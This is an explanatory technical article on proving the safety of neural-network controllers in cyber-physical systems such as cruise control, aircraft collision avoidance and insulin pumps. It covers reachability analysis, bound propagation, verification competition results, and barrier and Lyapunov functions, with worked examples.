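# Verification and certified safety for learning-enabled cyber-physical systems

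## What does it mean to prove that a learned controller is safe?

A cyber-physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or an insulin pump, is a physical process together with the sensors, software and actuators that control it. It is learning-enabled when a trained model, usually a neural network, makes or informs the control decisions. The model follows a rule produced by training rather than one written by a programmer. Tran and Xiang (2020) point out in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that a slight change in a network's input can produce an unexpected and wrong output. Computer scientists and control theorists have worked since the early 1990s on safety proofs for software that controls physical machines. Extending those proofs to neural networks is newer, and the yearly competitions for tools that attempt it began in 2019 and 2020.

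### The closed loop

Consider a car with adaptive cruise control that follows another car. The plant is the physical process under control, here the two cars on the road. Its state is the list of numbers that fixes how it will move next: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The controller, written π, is a function from measurements to an action, here a commanded acceleration. The action changes the state and the new state changes the next measurement, so plant and controller together form a closed loop. In symbols,

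x′ = f(x, π(x), w)

where x is the state, x′ is its rate of change, f is a model of the plant, and w is the disturbance, meaning anything that acts on the plant and that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind. A starting state and a course for w fix the whole path of the system over time, its trajectory.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard version of this example to compare verification tools. The acceleration a of the following car obeys a′ = −2a + 2u − 0.0001v², where u is the network's command and v is the car's speed, so the car responds to commands with a lag and air drag slows it slightly. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. It issues a new command every 0.1 seconds and holds it in between,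 so strictly speaking π acts on the last sampled state, not the current one.

The same equation describes a person with type 1 diabetes who wears an automated insulin pump. The plant is the patient's glucose metabolism, the action is the rate of insulin delivery, and the disturbances are meals and exercise.

### What counts as safe

A specification is a precise statement of what counts as safe. In the cruise control example, the lead car suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap must stay at or above 10 + 1.4v metres. When v is 30 metres per second, this is 52 metres. This is an avoid specification, which defines a set of unsafe states that no trajectory may enter. A reach-avoid specification adds a goal. For example, one of the competition's robots must keep clear of an obstacle for six seconds and be inside a target region at the end. Other specifications require the state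 to stay inside a set, as with a cart whose four state variables must all remain between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds.

Staying inside a set is logically equivalent to avoiding everything outside it. Describing safety as staying inside a set is useful when there is no time limit, because the usual method is then to find a forward invariant set, which trajectories never leave once they are in it. Barrier functions, covered later, are one way to find such a set. Reaching a goal is a different kind of requirement. A finite recording can show that a system violated "never hit the obstacle", but it can't show that the system violated "eventually arrive" unless the specification sets a deadline.

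Ordinary language easily becomes ambiguous when a requirement combines thresholds with times. Many researchers therefore write specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language that Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Smith and Leahy, 2026) gives a grammar in which the smallest formulas compare a measured quantity with a threshold. Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and", "or" and three operators for time. G[a,b] means "always between times a and b", F[a,b] means "at some time between a and b", and U[a,b] means that one condition holds until another becomes true within that window. The cruise control rule becomes G[0,5](gap − safe gap ≥ 0).

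A recorded signal either satisfies such a formula or violates it, and a robustness score measures by how much. The score for v ≥ c is v − c. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over its time window, and "at some time" takes the maximum.

A requirement on five hourly glucose readings, in mg/dL, might be that glucose never falls below 70 and is at least 100 at some point from hour 2 to hour 4. The formula is G[0,4](g ≥ 70) ∧ F[2,4](g ≥ 100).

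| Hour | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose g | 110 | 84 | 73 | 88 | 120 |
| g − 70 | 40 | 14 | 3 | 18 | 50 |
| g − 100 | 10 | −16 | −27 | −12 | 20 |

The "always" part has a score of 3, the smallest number in its row. The "at some time" part has a score of 20, the largest of −27, −12 and 20. The whole formula's score is the smaller of the two, 3. If the reading at hour 2 had been 66, the formula's score would have been −4.

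*Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states a theorem that a positive score means the signal satisfies the formula and a negative score means the signal violates it. A score of exactly zero doesn't determine whether the signal satisfies the formula. The size of the score is a safety margin. Each of the readings above could be off by any amount less than 3 mg/dL without changing the verdict, but a sensor error of 5 mg/dL could change it.

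The score has limits. Because "always" counts only the worst moment, five hours at 73 get the same score on the first requirement as one brief dip to 73. A single reading of 69 fails the formula, but clinicians more often look at time below range, the share of time a person spends under 70 mg/dL, which one low reading raises only slightly. The score also misses anything that happens between the hourly readings.

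### Testing, bounding and proving

A test campaign runs the loop from some starting states and checks each trajectory, while a proof covers every possible starting state at once. In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car starts anywhere from 90 to 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the following car starts at 10 to 11 metres and at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. These ranges define a box containing infinitely many starting states. A safety proof must show that the state stays out of the unsafe set throughout the five seconds, for every starting state in the box and every disturbance the model permits. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved this, the slowest in 3.2 seconds. They computed with whole sets of states, a technique the next section explains.

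Sampling can miss rare behaviour even with many runs. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a small four-mode system from 5,000 random starts, and only six runs entered one particular mode. They also mention a more realistic system in which nearly 100 million random simulations exposed no violation, although a more exhaustive method found one quite easily.

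Those 100 million runs still support a statistical claim if they were independent draws from a fixed distribution of starting states and disturbances. If a run fails with probability ε, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − ε)^N, which drops to 5% when ε is about 3/N. So 100 million clean runs would justify, with 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than about three runs in 100 million fail. This probability bound is weaker than a proof because someone could later find a violation without contradicting it. It also holds only for the distribution behind the samples, so it would no longer apply if the car went to a city where drivers brake harder.

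Most testing does not support even that much. Engineers choose cases they think are difficult, or they run a search, called falsification, that lowers the robustness score until it turns negative. Chen and Sankaranarayanan judge that falsification has had more success in industry than exhaustive methods. It is good at finding faults, but when it finds none, the result is only test evidence, with no estimate of how often the untested cases fail.

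"The controller is safe" can mean three things of different strengths: that no case in the model fails, that failures are rarer than a stated rate, or that a number of trials went well.

### Why the network alone is not enough

A neural network is a mathematical function, so we can prove properties of it without modeling the plant it controls. A typical result is that the output stays within some range for every input in another range. Tran and Xiang distinguish this from verifying the control loop, where the specification concerns the states of the plant.

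ACAS Xu, a system that gives turn advisories to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions, shows most clearly the gap between verifying a network's outputs and proving that the whole system is safe. An early prototype used 45 small networks to compress a very large lookup table, and these became a common test case for verification. Much of that work checked properties of a single network output, such as whether the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested whether the aircraft actually miss each other. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Working backwards from collision states, they usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one case, the aircraft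 was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advisories turned it back. A property of a single output cannot capture this failure, because it arises from a sequence of advisories that might each look reasonable in isolation.

Bak and Tran also ran random simulations of the same problem, in batches of 1.5 million runs. A batch produced about 17 collisions on average when the two aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they were closing vertically as well as horizontally. In 150 million runs of the second kind, no collision occurred with the own aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

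Proofs about a network alone are appealing partly because they can handle much larger models than proofs about the closed loop. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition for such proofs that includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whereas no controller in the closed-loop competition has more than a thousand neurons. For some control tasks, researchers combine the plant model, the controller and the safety condition into one large network. Because that network includes the plant, a proof about it is also a proof about the closed loop.

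### Sound, complete, and "unknown"

A verification method is sound if, given its assumptions, it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if it always proves a safe system safe and finds a counterexample for an unsafe one. Safety depends on soundness. Completeness is often impossible to achieve. Chen and Sankaranarayanan recount a result that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system reaches an unsafe state, even when the system only switches between constant velocities and has as few as three state variables.

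Most tools therefore give up completeness and over-approximate the reachable set, which is the set of all states that the loop can enter from the given starting states. The exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the tool computes a simpler set that is certain to contain it. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains some, the system may never reach any of them, so the tool has to return "unknown".

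An inconclusive answer of this kind depends on the analysis as much as on the system. In the closed-loop competition, the tool CORA returned "unknown" for one double pendulum controller. Another tool, CROWN-Reach, proved the same controller safe in 67 seconds after its developers had cut the starting set into 225 pieces. For a quadrotor, CORA found a proof in 33 seconds where a third tool, JuliaReach, did not. JuliaReach succeeded once its developers shrank each range of starting positions and speeds a hundredfold, but that proof covers far fewer starting conditions. No tool has settled a spacecraft docking problem, which has stayed open for another year although every simulation of it looks fine. It would be a mistake to read "unknown" in such a case as either "probably safe" or "unsafe".

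Bak and Tran's method shows how much a safety proof can depend on its assumptions. They round the aircraft's state to a grid before it enters the network, so that a finite number of network runs covers every possibility. With the own aircraft restricted to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved the rounded system safe by checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They note that this does not prove the unrounded system safe, so anyone relying on the proof would have to fly the rounded version.

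Verification tools are software too, and bugs can make them unsound. Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of 13 tools, ranging from one for the winning tool to 955 for an unfinished new entrant. Rounding is a deeper problem. Proofs usually assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect these details and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These were deliberate attacks, and an honestly trained network is unlikely to contain one, but they show that a proof about a network's mathematical model does not automatically hold when the network runs on real hardware.

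### What every proof assumes

A proof about a closed loop is a conditional statement, and at least five things belong in the condition.

- The plant model. Real cars have worn brakes and wet roads, and f has neither unless somebody puts them in. Timing is part of the model as well. Three tools proved a pendulum controller correct on the assumption that it updates every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, can only treat the controller as acting continuously, and on that assumption the same controller fails.
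- The starting states. The cruise control proof covers a speed range of 0.2 metres per second for each car. A car that starts outside the box is outside the theorem.
- The disturbances. The lead car in that benchmark brakes with one fixed command. In another benchmark the permitted error in acceleration is at most 0.0001. Larger disturbances are usually possible to include, but they make the over-approximation grow and an "unknown" more likely.
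- Sensing. Many proofs give the controller the true state. A camera or a glucose sensor supplies an estimate, and the proof carries over only if the model includes the error.
- The specification. Five seconds without a collision is a different promise from a journey without one. For perception it is hard to write a specification at all, as Tran and Xiang note: "avoid collisions" is easy to state for the whole car, but what it demands of the component that recognises pedestrians is much less clear.

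A proof that depends on these conditions is still useful. A test result depends on most of the same conditions, usually without anyone having written them down. But checking a proof involves checking both the mathematics and how well the model matches the machine, and a verifier checks only the mathematics.

The terms "certificate" and "certification" are easy to confuse. A safety certificate is a mathematical object, such as a barrier function, whose existence proves a safety property of a model. Certification is approval by an authority such as an aviation regulator. The report by Ladner and colleagues includes both. In one benchmark, tools check neural safety certificates for nine control tasks, which is a computational problem. Another benchmark, from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concerns a network that predicts when aircraft parts will wear out, and the company's stated motive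 is the need for approval from certification authorities. A valid certificate may be part of the evidence a company gives an authority, but the authority also has to judge whether the model describes the aircraft.

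## How can a neural controller be proved safe over a fixed period?

To prove a closed loop safe over a fixed period, a tool bounds all the states the system could reach. Starting from the full set of permitted initial states, it bounds every action the network could output and then every state the plant could enter as a result. It repeats this for each control step, checking each time that the resulting set contains no unsafe states. The hard part is keeping these over-approximations close to the true sets, which is already difficult for the network's outputs alone.

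### Bounding a network's output

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. The most common choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a network with one input x, anywhere from −1 to 1, two such neurons, and the output

y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x)

Suppose the specification says that y must never exceed 0.6. This holds because the maximum of y is 0.5, at x = 0. A graph makes this obvious, but a tool that handles hundreds of neurons needs a mechanical way to show it.

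The simplest way to bound y is interval arithmetic. Here x + 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1.5. The second ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying by −2 gives a range from −2 to 0. Adding the two ranges puts y between −2 and 1.5. These bounds are sound but far too loose to prove the limit of 0.6. The upper bound of 1.5 combines the first term's value at x = 1 with the second term's value at x = 0 or below, and no single input produces both.

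Linear relaxation avoids some of this error by keeping x in the formula. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line above it and a straight line below it. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the rules for a ReLU whose input z lies between ℓ and u:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If ℓ ≥ 0, the output is exactly z.
- If ℓ < 0 < u, the output is at least αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1, and at most u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

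Only the last case introduces error, and a neuron in that case is unstable. Both neurons in the example are. To bound y from above, the tool works backwards from the output. The first ReLU has a positive coefficient, so the tool substitutes its upper line, which is 0.75(x + 1). The second has a coefficient of −2, so the tool substitutes its lower line, αx. The result is

y ≤ 0.75 + (0.75 − 2α)x

With α = 0.375 the x term vanishes and y ≤ 0.75. With α = 0 the bound would be 1.5, no better than intervals, and with α = 1 it would be 2. Tools therefore search for good slopes, and any slope they try still gives a sound bound. In a deeper network they repeat the substitution layer by layer until the bound depends only on the input. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, the basic operation in training a network.

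A bound of 0.75 is still above the limit of 0.6, so the tool splits the input range in two and bounds each half separately, a method called branch-and-bound. On the half from −1 to 0, the second ReLU is exactly 0 and the first is at most 0.5(x + 1), so y ≤ 0.5. On the half from 0 to 1, both neurons pass their inputs through unchanged, so y = 0.5 − x, which is also at most 0.5. Both halves satisfy the limit, which completes the proof. Interval arithmetic would still have given a bound of 1.5 on the right half. If one half had failed, the tool would have kept splitting it until it had proved every piece, found a real violation or run out of time.

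A tool can also split on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs to that neuron as separate cases. The choice of split greatly affects the number of pieces. A common rule for splitting on the network's inputs is to pick the one whose coefficient in the linear bound, multiplied by the width of its range, is largest.

### From Reluplex to bound propagation

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first well-known verifier for a safety-critical network, and tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The name combines ReLU and simplex, the classic algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex first allows the input and output of each ReLU to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when repeated repairs fail. It ends with either an input that violates the property or a proof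 that no such input exists. The same paper showed that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time.

That result still holds, but it concerns the worst case, and later tools are much faster on the cases engineers care about. For large networks, bound propagation with branch-and-bound has superseded Reluplex. Its best-known implementation is α,β-CROWN, named for its adjustable slopes (α) and the multipliers (β) that incorporate neuron splits into the bounds. Li and colleagues attribute its advantage mainly to hardware. Exact solvers make little use of graphics processors, while α,β-CROWN uses one to bound tens of thousands of subproblems at once. It also saves computation by trying faster steps first. It runs a gradient-based search for a violation, then a single pass of bounds, and uses branch-and-bound only if both are inconclusive.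 The program accepts any function built from supported operations, so it can also check the conditions on a barrier function.

The ACAS Xu properties in those early tests concerned single network outputs. To rule out collisions like those Bak and Tran found, the bounds must also cover the plant's state as it changes over time.

### Why the link between state and action matters

Take a cart at distance x to the right of a wall, and let the unsafe states be x < 0. The plant and controller are

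x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u, u = −ReLU(x)

and the cart starts anywhere from 1 to 2. While x is positive, u = −x, so every step halves the distance and the cart never reaches the wall. Interval arithmetic gives a different picture.

| Step | Interval for u | Interval for x after the step | True set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−2, −1] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [−1.5, 0] | [−0.75, 1.5] | [0.25, 0.5] |

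After two steps, the computed set includes states beyond the wall. This is a false alarm, and it has the same cause as the loose bound on y, which is that interval arithmetic discards the dependence of u on x. The lower end of the first interval adds half of −2 to 1, but the controller issues −2 only when x is 2. The computation therefore includes the case of a cart that is near the wall but receives the strong command meant for a distant one.

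Linear bounds keep the dependence of u on x. Over [1, 2] the ReLU's input is always positive, so the relaxation is exact and u = −x. Substituting gives x(1) = 0.5x(0) and x(2) = 0.25x(0), which give the true reachable sets. When some neurons are unstable, the relaxation is no longer exact, but x still cancels against the linear part of u, and only the gap between the upper and lower lines adds error.

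With several state variables, a tool can lose the same kind of information between steps. Suppose it keeps only a range for each variable, so every set is a box, and the plant rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. The smallest upright box around a square tilted by 45 degrees has sides √2 times as long as the square's. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the computed box has sides 16 times as long and an area 256 times as large. Specialists call this the wrapping effect. A tool can avoid it by carrying linear bounds back through many steps to the starting state, which takes more computation, or by using sets of another shape.

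### Zonotopes, stars, Taylor models and integers

A zonotope is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where each weight ε ranges from −1 to 1. In the cart example, x = 1.5 + 0.5ε and u = −1.5 − 0.5ε. Because x and u share the same ε, adding half of u to x gives 0.75 + 0.25ε, which is the true set [0.5, 1]. Zonotopes preserve linear relationships exactly and rotate without growing. But every unstable neuron adds a new weight, so tools sometimes have to merge terms, which loses some precision. Zonotopes are also symmetric about their centres, and many reachable sets are not. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the weights and can therefore represent curved sets.

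Star sets replace the fixed range of the weights with a list of linear inequalities. A tool can then split a set exactly where a neuron's input changes sign and continue with both parts, so a ReLU layer introduces no error. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called NNV that works this way. In its exact mode, NNV can return the complete set of inputs that lead a network to violate a property, whereas most tools return a single example. However, n unstable neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ stars, and finding the range of even one variable in a star requires solving a linear program. NNV also has a mode that uses less computation but over-approximates.

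Taylor models suit the plant better than the network. They describe the state as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval that contains all remaining error. For angles up to 0.5 radians, for example, sin x equals x − x³/6 to within 0.0003. Taylor models can represent curved dependence on the starting state, which linear bounds cannot. However, the error interval tends to grow from step to step, and the polynomials become large. A cubic in 4 variables has 35 coefficients, and one in 12 variables has 455. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models only for the plant. For the network, CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds and JuliaReach uses zonotopes. This lets them use the best method for each half of the loop, but they have to convert between the two representations at every control step.

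Mixed-integer encodings describe no set directly. They write the whole loop as constraints and ask a general solver for the largest and smallest value that each state variable can take. A ReLU with input z between ℓ < 0 and u > 0 and output r becomes

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ uδ, r ≤ z − ℓ(1 − δ)

where δ is 0 or 1. If δ = 1 these force r = z, and if δ = 0 they force r = 0, so the encoding is exact. The tool replaces curved plant dynamics with upper and lower surfaces made of flat pieces, which are the only source of error, and the solver can reason about several time steps together. But each unstable neuron and each piece of surface adds yes-or-no choices, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of choices. The encoding also needs activation functions made of straight segments, which rules out smooth ones such as tanh.

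### Working backwards from the unsafe states

A tool can also work backward from the unsafe set to find the states that lead into it. In the cart example, a state with x ≥ 0 moves to 0.5x, which is not negative. A state with x < 0 receives no command and stays where it is. The only states that lead to the unsafe set are therefore those already in it, however many steps back the tool computes, so the starting interval [1, 2] is safe. This result holds without a time limit, which is the idea behind proofs for all future time.

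For most systems, backward analysis is harder than forward analysis because a network has no convenient inverse. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the two in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. FABRIC runs forward from the starting states for at least three quarters of the period and backward from the end of the period for the rest. The proof succeeds if no forward set contains an unsafe state and the last forward set contains no state from which the system might still reach one.

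A safety proof needs an over-approximation of the backward set, because leaving out a dangerous state would make the proof unsound. Proving that the system reaches a goal requires a backward set containing only states that are certain to reach it, and the last forward set must lie inside that set. FABRIC computes the dangerous set with mixed-integer programs. It searches the whole operating range to find a box, then repeats the search inside each new box while the box keeps shrinking. On a six-variable spacecraft-style attitude problem, the repetition made the set about 200 times smaller. For the goal set, FABRIC samples states, fits a box to those that succeed and then certifies the box with a forward run.

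FABRIC's benefit over forward analysis alone depends on how hard the problem is. On a model of a car with a large controller, one forward run took 2,928 seconds to check both the goal and safety. FABRIC checked them separately in 385 and 409 seconds, a total of 794, using only three backward steps out of 50. On an easy cart problem, FABRIC was three to five times slower for each property because forward analysis needed only two or three seconds. On attitude control, it proved safety up to 1.75 times faster but was slower for the goal, and took about twice as long for the two together. FABRIC was compared with another mixed-integer method, so it is unclear from these results how it would do against CORA or CROWN-Reach.

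### What the tools can verify

ARCH-COMP, the closed-loop competition that includes the cruise control example, gives the best view of what current tools can do. Its organisers run all tools on the same server. Five tools took part in 2025: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV and a new entrant, immrax, which derives interval and polytope bounds from a single trajectory of an enlarged system. All but NNV took part again in 2026, on the same 12 benchmarks. The table gives the 2026 results. Under "hidden layers", 5 × 20 means five layers of 20 neurons, and a dash means that the organisers do not list the size.

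| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | Proof by all four tools |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight), three controllers | 4 | 3 × 100 or 3 × 20 | Proof by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach for all three, by immrax for two |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 × 500 | Proof by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | nine networks of 5 × 20 | Proof in three of eight cases, violation in five |
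| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | Proof by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | – | Proof for one by CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, violation for the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | Violation |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | Proof by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | Proof by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | Unknown |
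| Robot navigation, two controllers | 4 | 2 × 64 | Proof for both by CORA and CROWN-Reach, for one by immrax and JuliaReach |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | Proof by CORA for a smaller starting set |

The table omits immrax's result for attitude control because the competition report lists it as a violation in one place and a proof in another.

Sasaki and colleagues describe the outcomes as essentially unchanged from 2025. Proofs did get faster, mostly in JuliaReach, whose developers rewrote its Taylor-model code. Its proof for the double pendulum now takes 14 minutes instead of 40, and its longest TORA proof takes 66 seconds instead of 232.

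The navigation benchmark shows that how a controller was trained can matter more than the choice of verification tool. It includes two controllers of identical size for the same robot. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on sets of states, which penalised erratic behaviour anywhere near a training point. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. Training on sets may be the easiest improvement available to an engineer who can still retrain the network.

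### CLIPPER

Bound propagation made open-loop verification fast, and *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) extends it to the whole loop. Its tool, CLIPPER, encloses each nonlinear term of the plant between two flat surfaces and adds it to the same computation graph as the network. This lets CLIPPER propagate linear bounds through many time steps of plant and controller together. If the bounds are too loose, it splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable at any time step. Splitting states midway through the period as well as at the start made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces.

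CLIPPER solved 10 of 12 instances taken from the 2025 competition, against eight for CORA, seven for immrax and four for CROWN-Reach. The specification fails in four of the 12, and for those "solved" means only that the tool finished computing a reachable set. CLIPPER certified six of the eight instances that the paper counts as satisfying their specifications, and CORA certified five. The table gives each tool's time in seconds on these eight. OvertPoly is an earlier mixed-integer tool.

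| Instance | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | no proof | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | no proof | 562 |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | no proof | no proof | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | no proof | 20.0 | 2.4 | unsupported |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 865 | 265 | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
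| Navigation, set-trained controller | 105.5 | 7.4 | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof | unsupported |

CLIPPER clearly improves on mixed-integer tools. It was faster than OvertPoly on every problem OvertPoly could handle, by a factor of about 50 on the unicycle, and it accepts smooth activation functions. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on three of the five instances that both certified, the three in which the vehicle turns. Akinwande and colleagues suspect the wrapping effect, because CLIPPER outputs its sets as boxes. None of the compared tools solved the quadrotor or docking problem, and the evidence that these two meet their specifications comes from sampled trajectories.

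### Why discrete-time and continuous-time results differ

The quadrotor is unsolved in this table, yet CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved it safe in the competition. The two tables concern different systems. The competition tools analysed continuously moving plants described by differential equations. CLIPPER and the other tools in this table analysed a discrete-time version, x(k+1) = x(k) + f·Δt, in which the rate of change f stays constant during each step. This method, called forward Euler integration, changes how the system behaves.

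TORA shows how much discretizing time can change the result. It is a cart on a frictionless spring, and the controller influences it only weakly. Without control, the real cart oscillates with constant amplitude. Under Euler integration, the amplitude grows by a factor of √(1 + Δt²) per step, which is 12% for half-second steps, or about threefold over ten steps. All four competition tools proved that two of the TORA controllers bring the continuous system to its goal within five seconds, but both controllers miss the goal in the discrete version. The single pendulum's controller also passes in continuous time and fails in discrete time.

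*Closing the Loop* gives the time step for TORA 1 as one second. The specification requires the cart's position to stay between −2 and 2, but with one-second steps it is −2.1 or lower at the third step from every permitted start, whatever the controller does. Five tools still certified the instance, so they presumably used a shorter step than the paper states. In that case, 20 steps cover less than the intended 20 seconds.

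A discrete-time proof also covers only the instants at which it checks the state. A car at 30 metres per second travels three metres between checks 0.1 seconds apart, and it could briefly violate the safety condition during that time. Continuous-time tools have to enclose all the motion in between.

For these reasons, neither kind of result can replace the other, and the CLIPPER comparison provides little evidence about which tool is best for a real machine. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues modified its source code. The modified version certified one of the eight instances. The original version and CORA each proved seven of the eight corresponding continuous-time problems. CLIPPER has not yet been tested on the continuous-time versions.

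### What limits reachability

On the competition's benchmarks, which use small controllers, most of the error came from the plant, and network size was not the main obstacle. CLIPPER could have split neurons to reduce the network's share of the error, but it never did. In the unicycle's network, only seven of the 500 neurons were unstable during the first pass, meaning that they could fall on either side of zero. The starting sets are so small that nearly every neuron stays on one side, and the network behaves almost like a linear function. Larger starting sets would make more neurons unstable. Camera-based controllers need much larger networks and also a model of the images the camera produces.

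The number of state variables matters more. Halving every side of a 12-dimensional box produces 4,096 boxes, and halving them again produces about 17 million. CROWN-Reach proved the quadrotor safe in 58 minutes by dividing its starting set into 1,024 pieces. CORA took about a hundredth of that time, so a better set representation can postpone the problem, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

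Frequent control decisions are another obstacle, because each one adds a little over-approximation that carries into the next. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten-second test. Only CORA verified it, after its developers cut each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original volume. The form of the specification can also make verification difficult. Spacecraft docking has simple dynamics and only four state variables, but the formula relating its speed limit to distance contains square roots, which Sasaki and colleagues name as the reason it remains unsolved. JuliaReach can prove it if the range of starting speeds is halved.

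The longest period over which any competition tool verified a full starting set was 20 seconds, on the TORA benchmark. An insulin pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, fewer than the cart-pole controller makes in ten seconds. But meals and exercise disturb the patient's glucose throughout the day, while most of these benchmarks include no disturbances. Even a successful proof for one day would have to be repeated the next morning, starting from the patient's glucose level at that time.

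## How can safety be proved for all future time?

If every state the patient could be in at the end of the day were also a permitted starting state, the insulin proof would cover the next day and every day after it. Proofs of safety for all future time use a stricter form of this idea. They require a forward invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves, even briefly, and which contains every starting state and no unsafe ones.

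Nobody has to compute trajectories to check this. A trajectory can leave a set only by crossing its boundary, so what matters is which way the system moves there. Let h(x) be a function that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. As the state moves, h changes at the rate

h′ = ∇h(x) · f(x, π(x))

where the gradient ∇h lists the slope of h in each state variable. This rate depends only on the current state. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the central result to Nagumo's work in the 1940s. The set is forward invariant exactly when h′ ≥ 0 at every boundary point, provided that the gradient is not zero there. The proviso matters. If x′ = −1 and h = x³, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and h′ = −3x² is zero at the boundary, yet the state moves straight through it.

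### Barrier functions

A barrier function meets a condition throughout the safe set and not only on its boundary:

h′ ≥ −αh, for some α > 0

On the boundary h is zero, so this reduces to Nagumo's condition. Inside the set, h may fall, but no faster than exponential decay at rate α. So h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), and if h starts positive, it stays positive forever. A larger α lets the system approach the boundary faster.

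Earlier versions required h′ ≥ 0 everywhere, so a car could never shorten its gap to the car ahead, even from 200 metres to 150. Ames and colleagues replace αh with any increasing function of h that is zero at zero. The condition is then no stricter than necessary when the safe set is closed and bounded and h has a nonzero gradient on its boundary. If some controller can keep the system inside such a set, h meets the condition for at least one of these functions. When the condition also holds outside the set, h rises wherever it is negative, so the system moves back towards the set if a disturbance pushes it out.

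### Lyapunov functions

Barrier functions show that a system stays within limits, but not where it ends up. Lyapunov functions, which are more than a century old, show that it settles at a target state x*. A Lyapunov function V behaves like energy in a system with friction:

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state
- V′ < 0 at every other state

Because V only falls, a trajectory that starts in a set V ≤ c can never leave it, so the set is forward invariant, as long as it is bounded and lies within the region where the conditions hold. V also cannot level off above zero, because it falls at every state other than x*. The trajectory must therefore approach x*. The states from which this happens form the region of attraction. If V′ ≤ −κV for some κ > 0, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt).

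### A complete example

Suppose the plant is x′ = x + u and states with |x| > 1 are unsafe. Without control, x′ = x, so any nonzero state grows exponentially. The controller u = −2x changes the dynamics to x′ = −x.

For V = x², the chain rule gives V′ = 2x·x′ = −2x² = −2V. All three Lyapunov conditions hold, and V(t) = V(0)e^(−2t), so every trajectory converges to 0.

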